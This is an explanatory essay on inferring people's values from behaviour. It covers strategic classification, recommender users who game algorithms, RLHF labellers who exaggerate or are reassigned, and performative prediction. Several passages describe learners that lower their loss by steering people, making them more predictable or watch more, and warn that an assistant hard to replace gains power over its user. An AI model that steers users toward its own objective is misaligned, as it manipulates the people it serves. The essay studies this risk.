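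Suppose watching a cat video is worth 1 to a user and skipping it is worth 0. The user believes that watching will fill the next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 0.8 each, instead of a mix of videos worth 1 each. Watching then yields 9 in total and skipping yields 10. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, this user watches 27% of the time, compared with 73% for someone who ignores the future. A reward learner that models people as responding only to the current video will estimate its value as −1, whether or not the user's belief about future recommendations is true.

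### Gaming a published rule

Strategic classification is a model of people who change their features to influence a decision about themselves. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a Stackelberg game between a Jury, which leads, and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can then alter their features, but doing so reduces their payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so they will make a change that turns a rejection into an acceptance if it reduces their payoff by less than 2. The Jury wants its decision to match what the Contestant deserved before they changed anything.

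Their opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books at home, which studies have found to be a good predictor of success. Suppose that pupils from homes with more than 100 books do well and others don't, that each book costs 0.05, and that a household will spend less than 2 to get its child admitted. If the school requires 101 books, a household with 62 can buy 39 more for 1.95 and get in. A school that expects this will require 140 instead. A household with 101 books can still get in by buying 39, but a household with 100 would need 40, which cost 2, so it doesn't buy them. The school then admits exactly the pupils who will do well.

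The higher bar works only if the school correctly predicts how families will respond. A family with 120 books that hasn't heard about the rule will miss out, although its child deserves a place. If a richer family feels the cost of a book as only 0.02, it can start with 41 books and buy enough to get in. And families with 101 to 139 books must all buy more just to get the places they would have had under the old rule if nobody had gamed it.

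When costs have this simple form, Hardt and colleagues show how to learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently from labelled examples. With arbitrary costs the problem is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that is only locally best. (Whether a rule settles down if the school keeps refitting it to each year's applicants is a separate question.)

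Some families will read the books they buy. If reading raises a child's performance, part of the change is real improvement, and the child may now deserve the place. Hardt and colleagues' game leaves this out, because it judges every decision by the Contestant's original features. To separate gaming from improvement, the school would need to know whether books cause success or are just more common in the homes of successful pupils. *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, a later paper by John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, makes this link between gaming and causation. The distinction between gaming and improvement resembles the one between adaptation and value change.

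### Listeners who want good recommendations

A Contestant wants to be accepted whether or not they deserve it, while someone using a music service usually wants it to learn their taste correctly. Even so, what that person does can depend on how they think the service learns. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results.

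Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their preferences and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the aim was to learn what the general population likes. For the first session, they asked everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, they divided people at random into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the third the same instructions as before.

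The player in fact chose all these songs at random, so nobody's behaviour affected what they heard. The table shows how each message changed behaviour in the second session, compared with people who didn't get it:

| What the researchers told people | Songs liked or disliked | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes count more | +2.9 | not significant | not significant |
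| Listening time counts more | −3.0 | not significant | not significant |
| Personal recommendations will follow | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

Cen and colleagues report that people who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them 1.9 times as much as people who thought listening time mattered, though the averages they give, 11.7 and 6.4 songs, make the ratio 1.8. Either way, a reward learner that counted likes would have inferred a large difference in enthusiasm between groups that differed only in one instruction.

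Cen and colleagues argue that a wish to do what the experimenters wanted could hardly explain the effect of promising recommendations. Each person saw only one version of the study's purpose, and neither version said which actions mattered, yet people who expected recommendations clicked more on controls that nobody had mentioned. The listening-time group also used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions didn't mention them. Younger and older people responded to the promise differently, which we wouldn't expect if they were all just trying to please the experimenters.

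The argument from the promise is the most convincing. The argument from age rests mainly on quick skips, the only measure in the main comparison on which the two age groups differed significantly. And anyone told that listening time will count for more can work out that likes will count for less, so a participant who wanted to please might well have stopped using likes.

Information about the algorithm made about the same difference to the half of participants who expected recommendations as to the half who didn't. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people were trying to shape their own recommendations, because the information should then have mattered most to those who expected them. Cen and colleagues found the result surprising and suggest that people brought assumptions and habits from other services. People who thought they were helping to measure public taste may also have wanted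 their answers to count. A reward learner would misinterpret their behavior whether they acted from self-interest or a wish to help.

At the end, the researchers asked whether people "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so on other platforms, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave two examples of the behaviour.

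The answers do show how varied the behaviour is. Some people browse privately or keep several accounts so that a friend's link won't affect their recommendations. One person leaves unwanted videos playing and walks out of the room, to stay unpredictable. Another hated a Blink-182 song that came up during the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up because they love the band and punk music in general. The thumbs-up is false as a rating of that song, but a learner could get good information from it by treating it as an instruction about future songs, in this case to play more punk.

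This also makes algorithms harder to compare. If a new recommender gets more likes than the old one, people may enjoy its choices more, or they may be giving more likes to try to correct it.

Cen and colleagues told people how the algorithm worked. Users normally have to find out for themselves, but they can work out at least some of how a system learns from them. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) reports a study in which some people used an assistant that adapted to their feedback only in every other interaction. Several of them could identify which sessions reflected their earlier feedback, and several users of a version that never adapted noticed that their ratings seemed to make no difference.

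### Teaching a machine to be fair

People may also want a system to learn something other than their usual behavior. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The researchers' university, WashU, reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. People who thought their decisions would train an AI were more likely to seek a fair share, even when it cost them money.

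Someone who gives up two dollars in this way may be paying for a fairer machine as well as for fair treatment. If so, a learner that attributes the whole amount to fair treatment will overestimate how much they value being treated fairly. The behaviour also continued after the researchers told people that their decisions were no longer training anything. This could be a habit, or people's values could have changed so that they cared more about fairness. Behaviour after the training ends may therefore be a poor baseline, like manual driving after a month of assistance.

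### Praise that depends on the pupil

People who train a machine with rewards and punishments also think about how it will behave later. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, people gave feedback on a slider from −50 (harsh punishment) to +50 (high praise).

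The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was either bad (straight across the green), alright (a safe but slow route) or good (the fastest safe route). In the third round, every dog took the slow route. The researchers then compared how people rated the first step of that round:

| Earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same step | Is the step better than what the dog did before? |
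|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | Yes |
| Alright | −18.3 | No, the same |
| Good | −10.8 | No, worse |

Everyone had the same goal and saw the dog take the same step, but people tended to praise the step if the dog had behaved badly before and punish it otherwise. A system that treated these ratings as a reward function would learn that the step was good from one group's ratings and bad from the others'.

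MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected value if the learner keeps acting as it does now. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle route has an advantage of +5 when the learner always takes the worst route, and −5 once it always takes the best. The best route's advantage falls from 10 to 0 as the learner adopts it, which would explain why trainers praise less over time, although they may also get tired.

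Advantage doesn't explain why people punished the dog that had been alright. It repeated what it had done before, so the advantage of the step was zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against the behaviour the trainer wants. That explains the punishment, but not why people praised the same step from a dog that had been bad. People seem to have judged the step against both the dog's earlier behaviour and the behaviour they wanted, or perhaps they lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

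A learner that ignores how people's feedback changes during training can unlearn what it was taught. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a wheeled robot and an older method, TAMER, which treats each piece of feedback as an example of the reward for an action. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using a quick burst of rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed, and the trainer gave it a single reward. Because this was much less than the earlier burst, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove forward.

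Their own algorithm, COACH, treats any positive feedback as a reason to do the action more often. It learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, with one of the researchers as trainer. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can perform poorly with each of three styles of feedback, including feedback that follows the advantage. They offer a variant that provably converges for all three. COACH also learns what to do without estimating a reward function, so a system designed to learn the trainer's values would still have to infer them from the ratings, taking into account what the trainer thought the robot was already doing.

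### Showing and doing

Someone demonstrating a task to a robot may do it normally or in a way that makes the goal clear. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call the first kind of demonstrator literal and the second pedagogic. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

In one example, a robot may use the pavement but has to learn from a person whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass and pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it raises that probability to two thirds. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it raises the probability to 100%, because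 a pedagogic person would have used the grass if it were allowed.

If the person was teaching, the literal robot has drawn the right conclusion too weakly, and more demonstrations will strengthen it. If the person just happened to take the pavement, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false. Milli and Dragan prove that misreading a literal person as a teacher never turns out better than the opposite mistake, whatever the task. Their argument has two steps:

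- A literal robot does at least as well with a person who teaches as with one who doesn't, because the teaching is meant to help that robot.
- With a person who doesn't teach, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because its assumption is correct.

They then tested this on demonstrations from 60 people, collected for an earlier study. People moved through a grid towards a goal, crossing coloured tiles that were either safe or lost them points. Some earned points only for themselves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the points it earned. People in this second group often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles. As expected from the proof, the pedagogic robot, which wrongly assumed that the first group was teaching, identified the unsafe colours less accurately than the literal robot, which wrongly assumed that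 the second group was not.

The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people *were* trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. But in simulations, this mix of people lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy only to about 90%, which was not enough to explain the result. People must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan didn't identify.

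A more accurate model of people would not necessarily help. Milli and Dragan construct an example with nine observations, each with one of two hidden causes. One model makes the observations four times as likely as the other does, but when used to infer the causes from the observations, it gives the correct set a probability of only 0.125, against 0.148 for the other model. A developer who picks a human model by how well it predicts behaviour can therefore end up with one that is worse at inferring what caused the behaviour.

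The proof is a reason to prefer the literal assumption when nobody knows whether a demonstrator is teaching. It doesn't justify taking all behaviour literally, because it requires that the person and the robot have the same goal and that the person's teaching helps a literal robot. The parents with unread books don't meet the first condition. Trying to help isn't enough to meet the second. For example, the trainer who gave TAMER a single reward was trying to help, but made it worse.

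### Strategic feedback to language models

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Usually many people contribute comparisons, and if they disagree about what the model should do, they have a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

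Suppose a developer asks five people how formal a chatbot should be and uses the average. Their true preferences are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9, so honest answers average 5. If the last person answers 29 instead, the average becomes 9, which is what that person wanted. The median would stay at 4 however much that person exaggerated.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for RLHF. With an existing method designed for people with different preferences, a single strategic person can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, but with $k$ people, any strategyproof method can end up achieving only $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either obey one fixed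 person or choose between two fixed options.

Their remedy is to estimate each person's reward function separately and take the median of each part, with an allowance for uncertainty. This removes most of the incentive to misreport if there is enough data and if the model's behaviour can vary independently on each feature people care about. The second condition is hard to meet, because a chatbot's formality, length and warmth tend to vary together. The results also cover only what people could gain by misreporting, not how many labellers do it.

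Developers can try to get people to behave as a system's model of them assumes, rather than adjusting the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a vehicle that earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Someone might prefer the clip with more points or the one with better decisions, and a system learning from their choices needs to know which standard they used. Training people to use a particular standard made their choices follow it closely. Changing only the wording of the question also worked in some cases. In a follow-up, though, people trained on one task did not apply one of the standards to a new task, possibly because they were tired.

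The experiments are encouraging for developers who can train their labellers. They also show that instructions, like the display in the cursor game, can change the preferences people express even when outcomes are scored the same way.

Feedback can change when different people rate each response, even if everyone answers honestly and in the same way as before. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used existing records of people's judgements to simulate an organisation that chooses who rates which chatbot responses. The organisation did not change how many responses each person rated or how many people rated each response, but it used past ratings to send responses to the people most likely to call them unsafe. In one test, the model trained on these ratings flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, against 16% when assignments ignored past ratings. In another, the figures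 were 5% and 0%. A reward learner that receives only the average rating for each response cannot distinguish this change in assignments from a community becoming more cautious.

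## What happens when a model is refitted to people who respond to it

When people's behaviour no longer matches a model's predictions, developers usually collect new data and refit the model. This works if the behaviour changed for reasons unrelated to the model. If people were responding to the model, refitting it will change their behaviour again. For example, if a school selects pupils by how many books their families own, it may raise the threshold every year as families keep buying more. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated refitting stops changing the model. Even then, the model can predict behaviour perfectly and still be badly wrong about what people would do without it.

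### Stable models and optimal models

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source, and the best model has the lowest average loss, a score for how bad its predictions are. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a *distribution map*, $D(\theta)$, which maps a model's settings $\theta$ to the data that people produce once that model is in use. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, and so cause some of the defaults it predicted. A traffic app that predicts an empty road may draw enough drivers to fill it.

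The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it causes:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss and $z$ is a data point. The model appears twice, once in the predictions and once in the behaviour they are compared with.

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data it causes, so refitting would return the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of any model, with each model judged on the behaviour it would cause.

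A developer can check stability by refitting the model to current data and seeing whether the model changes. Checking optimality is much harder, because current data generally don't show how people would behave under a model nobody has deployed. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, where nothing you hear challenges what you already believe.

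### When refitting settles

Suppose a video service predicts how many minutes people will spend watching a video, and shows the video more prominently when the prediction is higher. Without promotion, people would watch for 1 minute on average. Each predicted minute adds $e$ minutes to that average by making the video easier to find, so average viewing is $1 + e\theta$, where $\theta$ is the prediction. After each round, the service sets $\theta$ to the latest average.

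Let $e$ be 0.5. The first estimate comes from data collected before the service used a model, so it is 1 minute, which is correct for people who meet no model. Once the service acts on this estimate, people watch for 1.5 minutes, so the estimate is wrong for them. The second estimate is therefore 1.5, which raises viewing to 1.75 minutes, and later estimates approach 2. At an estimate of 2, people watch for $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ minutes, so the estimate is correct, but only for people who meet the model.

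Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

$$\text{sensitivity} < \frac{\text{strong convexity}}{\text{smoothness}}$$

- *Sensitivity* is the most that the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average shift in the data points that would turn one distribution into the other. In the video example, it is the size of $e$.
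- *Strong convexity* is the minimum curvature of the loss as the settings change. When the loss curves sharply, its lowest point is harder to shift.
- *Smoothness* is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Despite the name, a larger number means that changes in the data pull harder on the fit.

Changing the model by one unit therefore moves the next fit by at most sensitivity times smoothness divided by strong convexity. If this number is below 1, the corrections shrink. For half the squared error, $(\theta - y)^2/2$, where $y$ is what a person does, strong convexity and smoothness are both 1, so the corrections shrink if $e$ is between −1 and 1. If $e$ is 0.5, each correction is half the size of the previous one.

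Perdomo and colleagues also show that refitting can fail if any part of the condition is not met. In one example, everyone responds with 1 if the estimate is below a half and with 0 otherwise, so the refitted estimate alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Traffic forecasts could alternate similarly if drivers avoid a route whenever an app predicts congestion and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts a clear road.

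The guarantee also assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcomes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail when the developer sees outcomes only for people the model accepted. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, a coding agent that asks for approval of only some actions has no record of whether the user would have approved the others.

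### Recovering what people would have done

The estimates in the video example are enough to work out what people would do without promotion. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to do this from two successive refits. The estimates rose by 0.5 and then by 0.25, so $e$ is $0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. The baseline is the second estimate minus $e$ times the first, or $1.5 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1$.

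This method would be very useful to a reward learner, but it requires the baseline and people's response to stay constant. Suppose instead that nobody responds to the model, but a news story raises the video's average viewing time from 1 minute to 1.5 and then 1.75. The service would record the same three estimates and wrongly conclude that the baseline was still 1 minute and that its own promotion had caused the increase. Hardt notes that the method needs further assumptions if the baseline or the response can change over time.

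Hardt also considers feedback strong enough ($e$ of 1 or more) to make the estimates in the video example grow without limit. A large enough penalty on high predictions prevents this, however strong the positive feedback. The penalty makes the predictions too low, but they still rank the videos by their baselines if the feedback is equally strong for every video. He argues that suitably controlled refitting will eventually find the quality on a site where clicks depend 90% on display and 10% on quality.

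But feedback is often stronger for some videos than for others. Suppose people would watch video A for 1 minute and video B for 0.8 without promotion, but B has a more tempting thumbnail, so the feedback strength $e$ is 0.6 for B and only 0.2 for A. Ordinary refitting then settles on predictions of 1.25 minutes for A and 2 for B, which reverses the ranking. This is consistent with Hardt's mathematics, in which stable predictions need not be proportional to the baselines when feedback is unequal. Even an accurate baseline ranking would only show what people watch without promotion, which may differ from what they value.

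### When the learner gains by moving people

In the first video example, the stable model is also optimal if the loss is squared error and the spread of viewing times stays the same. A different loss can separate the two. Let the service use

$$\ell(y;\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 - \theta y$$

where $y$ is the number of minutes a person watches, and let $e$ be 0.25. If viewing were fixed, the best $\theta$ would be average viewing, just as with squared error. Refitting therefore settles where $\theta = 1 + 0.25\theta$, which gives $4/3$.

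To find the optimum, we replace $y$ with the average viewing that each model causes:

$$PR(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 - \theta(1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\theta) = \tfrac{1}{4}\theta^2 - \theta$$

This is lowest at $\theta = 2$.

| Model | Predicted minutes | Minutes people watch | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Stable | 1.33 | 1.33 | −0.89 |
| Optimal | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |

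The optimal model overestimates viewing by half a minute, but it has the lowest loss because the high prediction makes people watch more. If the service switched from the stable model to the optimal one and people kept watching for 1.33 minutes, the loss would rise from −0.89 to −0.67. But they increase their viewing to 1.5 minutes, and the loss falls to −1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between *learning*, which is fitting current behaviour better, and *steering*, which is moving people to where the loss is lower. In this example, steering lowers the loss by more than the worse fit raises it.

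The incentive comes from leaving a term out of the loss. Half the squared error is $\theta^2/2 - \theta y + y^2/2$. When behaviour is fixed, the last term doesn't affect which model is best, so a developer might reasonably drop it. Once the model affects behaviour, dropping that term rewards the service for increasing viewing.

A model can also lower its squared error by steering the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose odds depend on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads for one type of case, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model predicts 83%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. It forecasts the odds less accurately, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the coin has become more predictable. A system trained only to predict people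 accurately could similarly reduce its error by making them easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the settings of stable and optimal models are close when sensitivity is low compared with strong convexity and the loss doesn't change too sharply with the data. This doesn't protect the person, because "optimal" means best for the learner, whose loss need not include anything the person cares about. In game-theoretic terms, the developer of an optimal model is a Stackelberg leader, like the third machine in the cursor game, which led people to the point that was best for the machine.

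### Accurate predictions that nobody should want

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. If the forecast is plotted along the bottom of a graph and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal line on which the outcome equals the forecast.

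Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can always find accurate forecasts efficiently, even if people respond abruptly. Accurate here means that outcomes match the forecasts on average, both overall and within many chosen groups of cases. The result covers bounded outcomes when a forecast affects the outcome but not the facts the forecast is based on. The algorithm makes a series of forecasts, corrects its forecasting rule as the outcomes arrive, and keeps every version of the rule. It then picks one of these versions at random for each new case.

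He then shows that such forecasts can be nearly useless. Suppose the true chance of an event is always 1 percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and 1 point below it otherwise. No single forecast can match the true chance. But a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a number just above it will be right on average, and can come as close as desired to passing any smooth statistical test. The event then happens about half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can produce here. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.01.

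Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster must sometimes steer the outcome. His example shows that accuracy on the data a forecast causes is a poor goal, but that low squared error isn't enough either. Forecasts of 0% and 100% have equally low error, but the choice between them matters a great deal if the event is a patient's recovery.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes the same problem in medicine, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die. If doctors respond to a high predicted risk by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of the prediction, which then counts as correct. A model that predicts who will return to hospital can have the opposite problem. If doctors respond by giving high-risk patients extra care that keeps them at home, the predictions may look wrong even though they helped.

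Reward learners face this difficulty whenever developers judge them by how well they predict behaviour. If a learner treats minutes watched as a measure of how much people like a video, in the first example it will settle on a value of 2 for a video that people would watch for 1 minute if left alone. More data from the same service would only confirm the estimate. The model's stability does not show that its explanation is right either. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, a 2026 paper, proves that a broad class of standard learning algorithms reaches stability if the developer chooses at random among several models. Developers may therefore reach stability without asking why people behave as they do.

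### People who respond slowly

The original framework assumes that people have finished responding before the developer refits the model, and that deploying the same model again always produces the same behaviour. Traffic may settle within hours of a new forecast, but loan applicants can take years to learn how a bank's model works. Exoskeleton users needed about two hours of assisted walking to adapt.

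*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension by Gavin Brown and colleagues in which people's behaviour depends on both the current model and how they behaved in the previous round. In one version, a fixed share of people respond to the model in each round while the rest carry on as before.

Suppose half of the viewers in the first video example respond in each round, with $e$ still at 0.5. The service's estimates are now 1, 1.25, 1.44 and 1.58, so they still approach 2, but more slowly. If the service uses Hardt's two-refit calculation, which assumes an immediate response, it will get $e = 0.1875/0.25 = 0.75$ and a baseline of $1.25 - 0.75 = 0.5$. It will then wrongly conclude that people would watch for only half a minute if left alone, even though it correctly predicts that viewing will approach 2 minutes.

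The developer could wait longer between refits, but that would leave a poorly fitting model in use for longer. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when people adapt slowly and the developer has to learn from real deployments. Reducing the number of deployments would help, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses methods from game theory to do this, on the grounds that deploying a model often costs far more than collecting data.

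A map that depends only on the current model also cannot describe lasting habits, such as the long glances away from the road that drivers kept taking after they stopped using lane-keeping assistance.

### How far a company can move people

*Performative power* measures how much a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. For each change the company could make, we estimate how differently each person would behave because of it, and average this difference across people. The company's performative power is the largest of these averages. A company with none can improve its predictions only by learning more about how people already behave, while a company with a lot may also be able to improve them by steering people towards behaviour that it predicts better.

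Researchers can estimate a lower limit by measuring the effect of any one change. *Performative Power* (2022) uses a study of search advertising in which moving an advert from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, a 21% increase over the second-position average of about 0.023.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite online experiments in which consistently moving the top search result down the page affected as much as 66% of its traffic. They use this figure to estimate Google's power over a shopping-comparison site. They assume that 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, that 70% of those arrive when the site is in one of the top two positions, and that the average effect in those positions is 80% of the 66%. Multiplying these numbers suggests that Google could affect about 30% of the site's traffic. The estimate depends on the assumed shares, but it shows how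 an effect measured on one page can be used to estimate influence over a market.

In a simple economic model in "Performative Power", personalised predictions increase a company's power over its users, and that power falls to zero if a second company offers an identical service. By this reasoning, an assistant that knows its user well and is hard to replace would have a lot of power over that person. But performative power measures only how much a company can change people's behaviour, so a company that helps people find what they want may have as much of it as one that manipulates them.

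### How often researchers have measured the response

Researchers have measured particular effects of models on behaviour, but the full map, which would show how people behave under each possible model, remains almost entirely theoretical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has collected such a map from real deployments. Most experiments add an assumed response to a real data set. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real credit records but simulated applicants who each shifted the features they could change in proportion to the model's weights. This can show whether refitting converges under the assumed response, but not whether real loan applicants respond that way.

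A real map would be hard to collect. Each deployment shows how people respond to one model, and testing many models on people could be expensive or unethical. The advertising and search figures each measure the effect of one change in position, which is a small part of a map. The cursor games come closer because they record where people settle with the same machine at several speeds, but the people's only task was to shrink a shape on a screen.

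When predictions affect only outcomes, developers can sometimes estimate that effect from past records by treating the old prediction as one more input. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe researchers using this approach to look for effects of a system in Wisconsin that warns schools which pupils may drop out. If the warnings lead to effective help, they should prevent some of the dropouts they predict. But a model's predictions usually depend entirely on facts about the person, so developers may not be able to separate the effect of a prediction from the effects of those facts. Some random variation in the predictions would make this possible.

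Fybish and Susnjak, who reviewed 84 works, propose a grid to help developers judge how strongly a model influences people and how serious the consequences could be. The grid seems sensible for deciding which systems need attention, but unless developers measure how people respond to a model, they will often have to guess how strong its influence is.

### Why people moved

Performative prediction doesn't explain why people change their behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that the distribution map doesn't specify any mechanism, and they regard this simplicity as a virtue. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) similarly notes that the framework relies on assumptions about how smoothly people respond, whereas other models describe what people want.

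Leaving out the mechanism makes the mathematics widely applicable and avoids the risk of building on a mistaken theory of behaviour. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, refitting can settle under natural conditions if applicants are perfectly rational, as is commonly assumed, but there may be no stable model if even a small share of them don't act strategically.

A reward learner has to model the mechanism behind people's response, because it infers their values from their behaviour. In the first video example, people may watch for an extra minute because the video is easier to find, because they trust the service's judgement, or because repeated viewing has given them a taste for it. The distribution map would be the same in all three cases. The third is the only case in which people's values change, and the only one in which a higher estimate of how much they like the video might be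 correct.

The framework also doesn't represent people who are not exposed to any model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that it therefore cannot define the effect of deploying a model compared with having none. The video example avoided this problem by treating a prediction of zero as having no model. On a real service, a prediction of zero might rank the video so low that nobody would find it.

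*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds changes that the model didn't cause, such as a video becoming popular because of a news story, and weights them against people's response to the model. This is more realistic, but it still treats a viewer whose tastes the service has changed the same as one who just clicks on whatever is at the top of the page, because both are responding to the model.

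## Why behaviour alone cannot separate adaptation from changed values

More data from the same video service would not show which viewers' tastes had changed. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Two explanations predict exactly the same data, so no amount of that data can support one over the other. In reward learning, each explanation pairs a reward function with a model of how a person acts on it, and a change in either can produce the same new behaviour. Rawat and Rust call this one of the foundational challenges shared by economists and machine-learning researchers.

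### One change, two explanations

Suppose a woman uses a joystick to guide a robot arm to a cup. Without assistance, she steers strongly towards the cup in 90% of trials. With assistance, she does so in only 20%. She may care less about the cup, or she may have learned that the arm will get there anyway.

Write the value of steering strongly, compared with steering weakly, as

$$wd - 2$$

where $w$ is how much she wants the cup, $d$ is how much difference she believes strong steering makes to getting it, and 2 is the extra effort. Without help, $d$ is 1. Under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$, steering strongly 90% of the time implies a value of 2.2, so $w$ is 4.2. Steering strongly 20% of the time implies a value of −1.4, so $wd$ has fallen to 0.6. Either $w$ fell from 4.2 to 0.6, or $d$ fell from 1 to 0.15. Both may also have fallen part of the way, with $w$ at 2.1 and $d$ at 0.29.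 More assisted trials would measure the product more precisely but reveal nothing about the two factors.

Suppose the learner starts by giving each of the two pure explanations a probability of 50%. Both predict weak steering with probability 0.8, so a weak trial multiplies both by 0.8, and rescaling brings them back to 50%. A strong trial multiplies both by 0.2, with the same result, so each explanation is still at 50% after a thousand assisted trials. A learner that makes the stationarity assumption does worse. It keeps $d$ at 1, which rules out reliance, so it becomes more and more certain that she has stopped caring.

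Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for people who misperceive outcomes. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time, but a person mistakes half of all successes for failures. That person will learn and choose exactly like someone who sees outcomes accurately but whose option succeeds 40% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two people apart. In simulations, even the best possible classifier was right only half the time after 800 choices.

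### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest theory that fits a person's behaviour isn't enough to work out what they value. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner therefore contains all the person's skills, beliefs and biases. Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and just produce that behaviour.

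Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and some absurd pairs add almost nothing to that minimum. For the woman with the joystick, these include:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just makes these movements.
- She wants to make exactly these movements, each for its own sake, and always does what she wants.
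- She dislikes exactly these movements, and always does what she likes least.

Every sensible pair of a goal and a way of planning has an opposite that is about equally simple. Here, the opposite pair describes a woman who wants the cup to stay where it is but always plans as though she wanted it moved.

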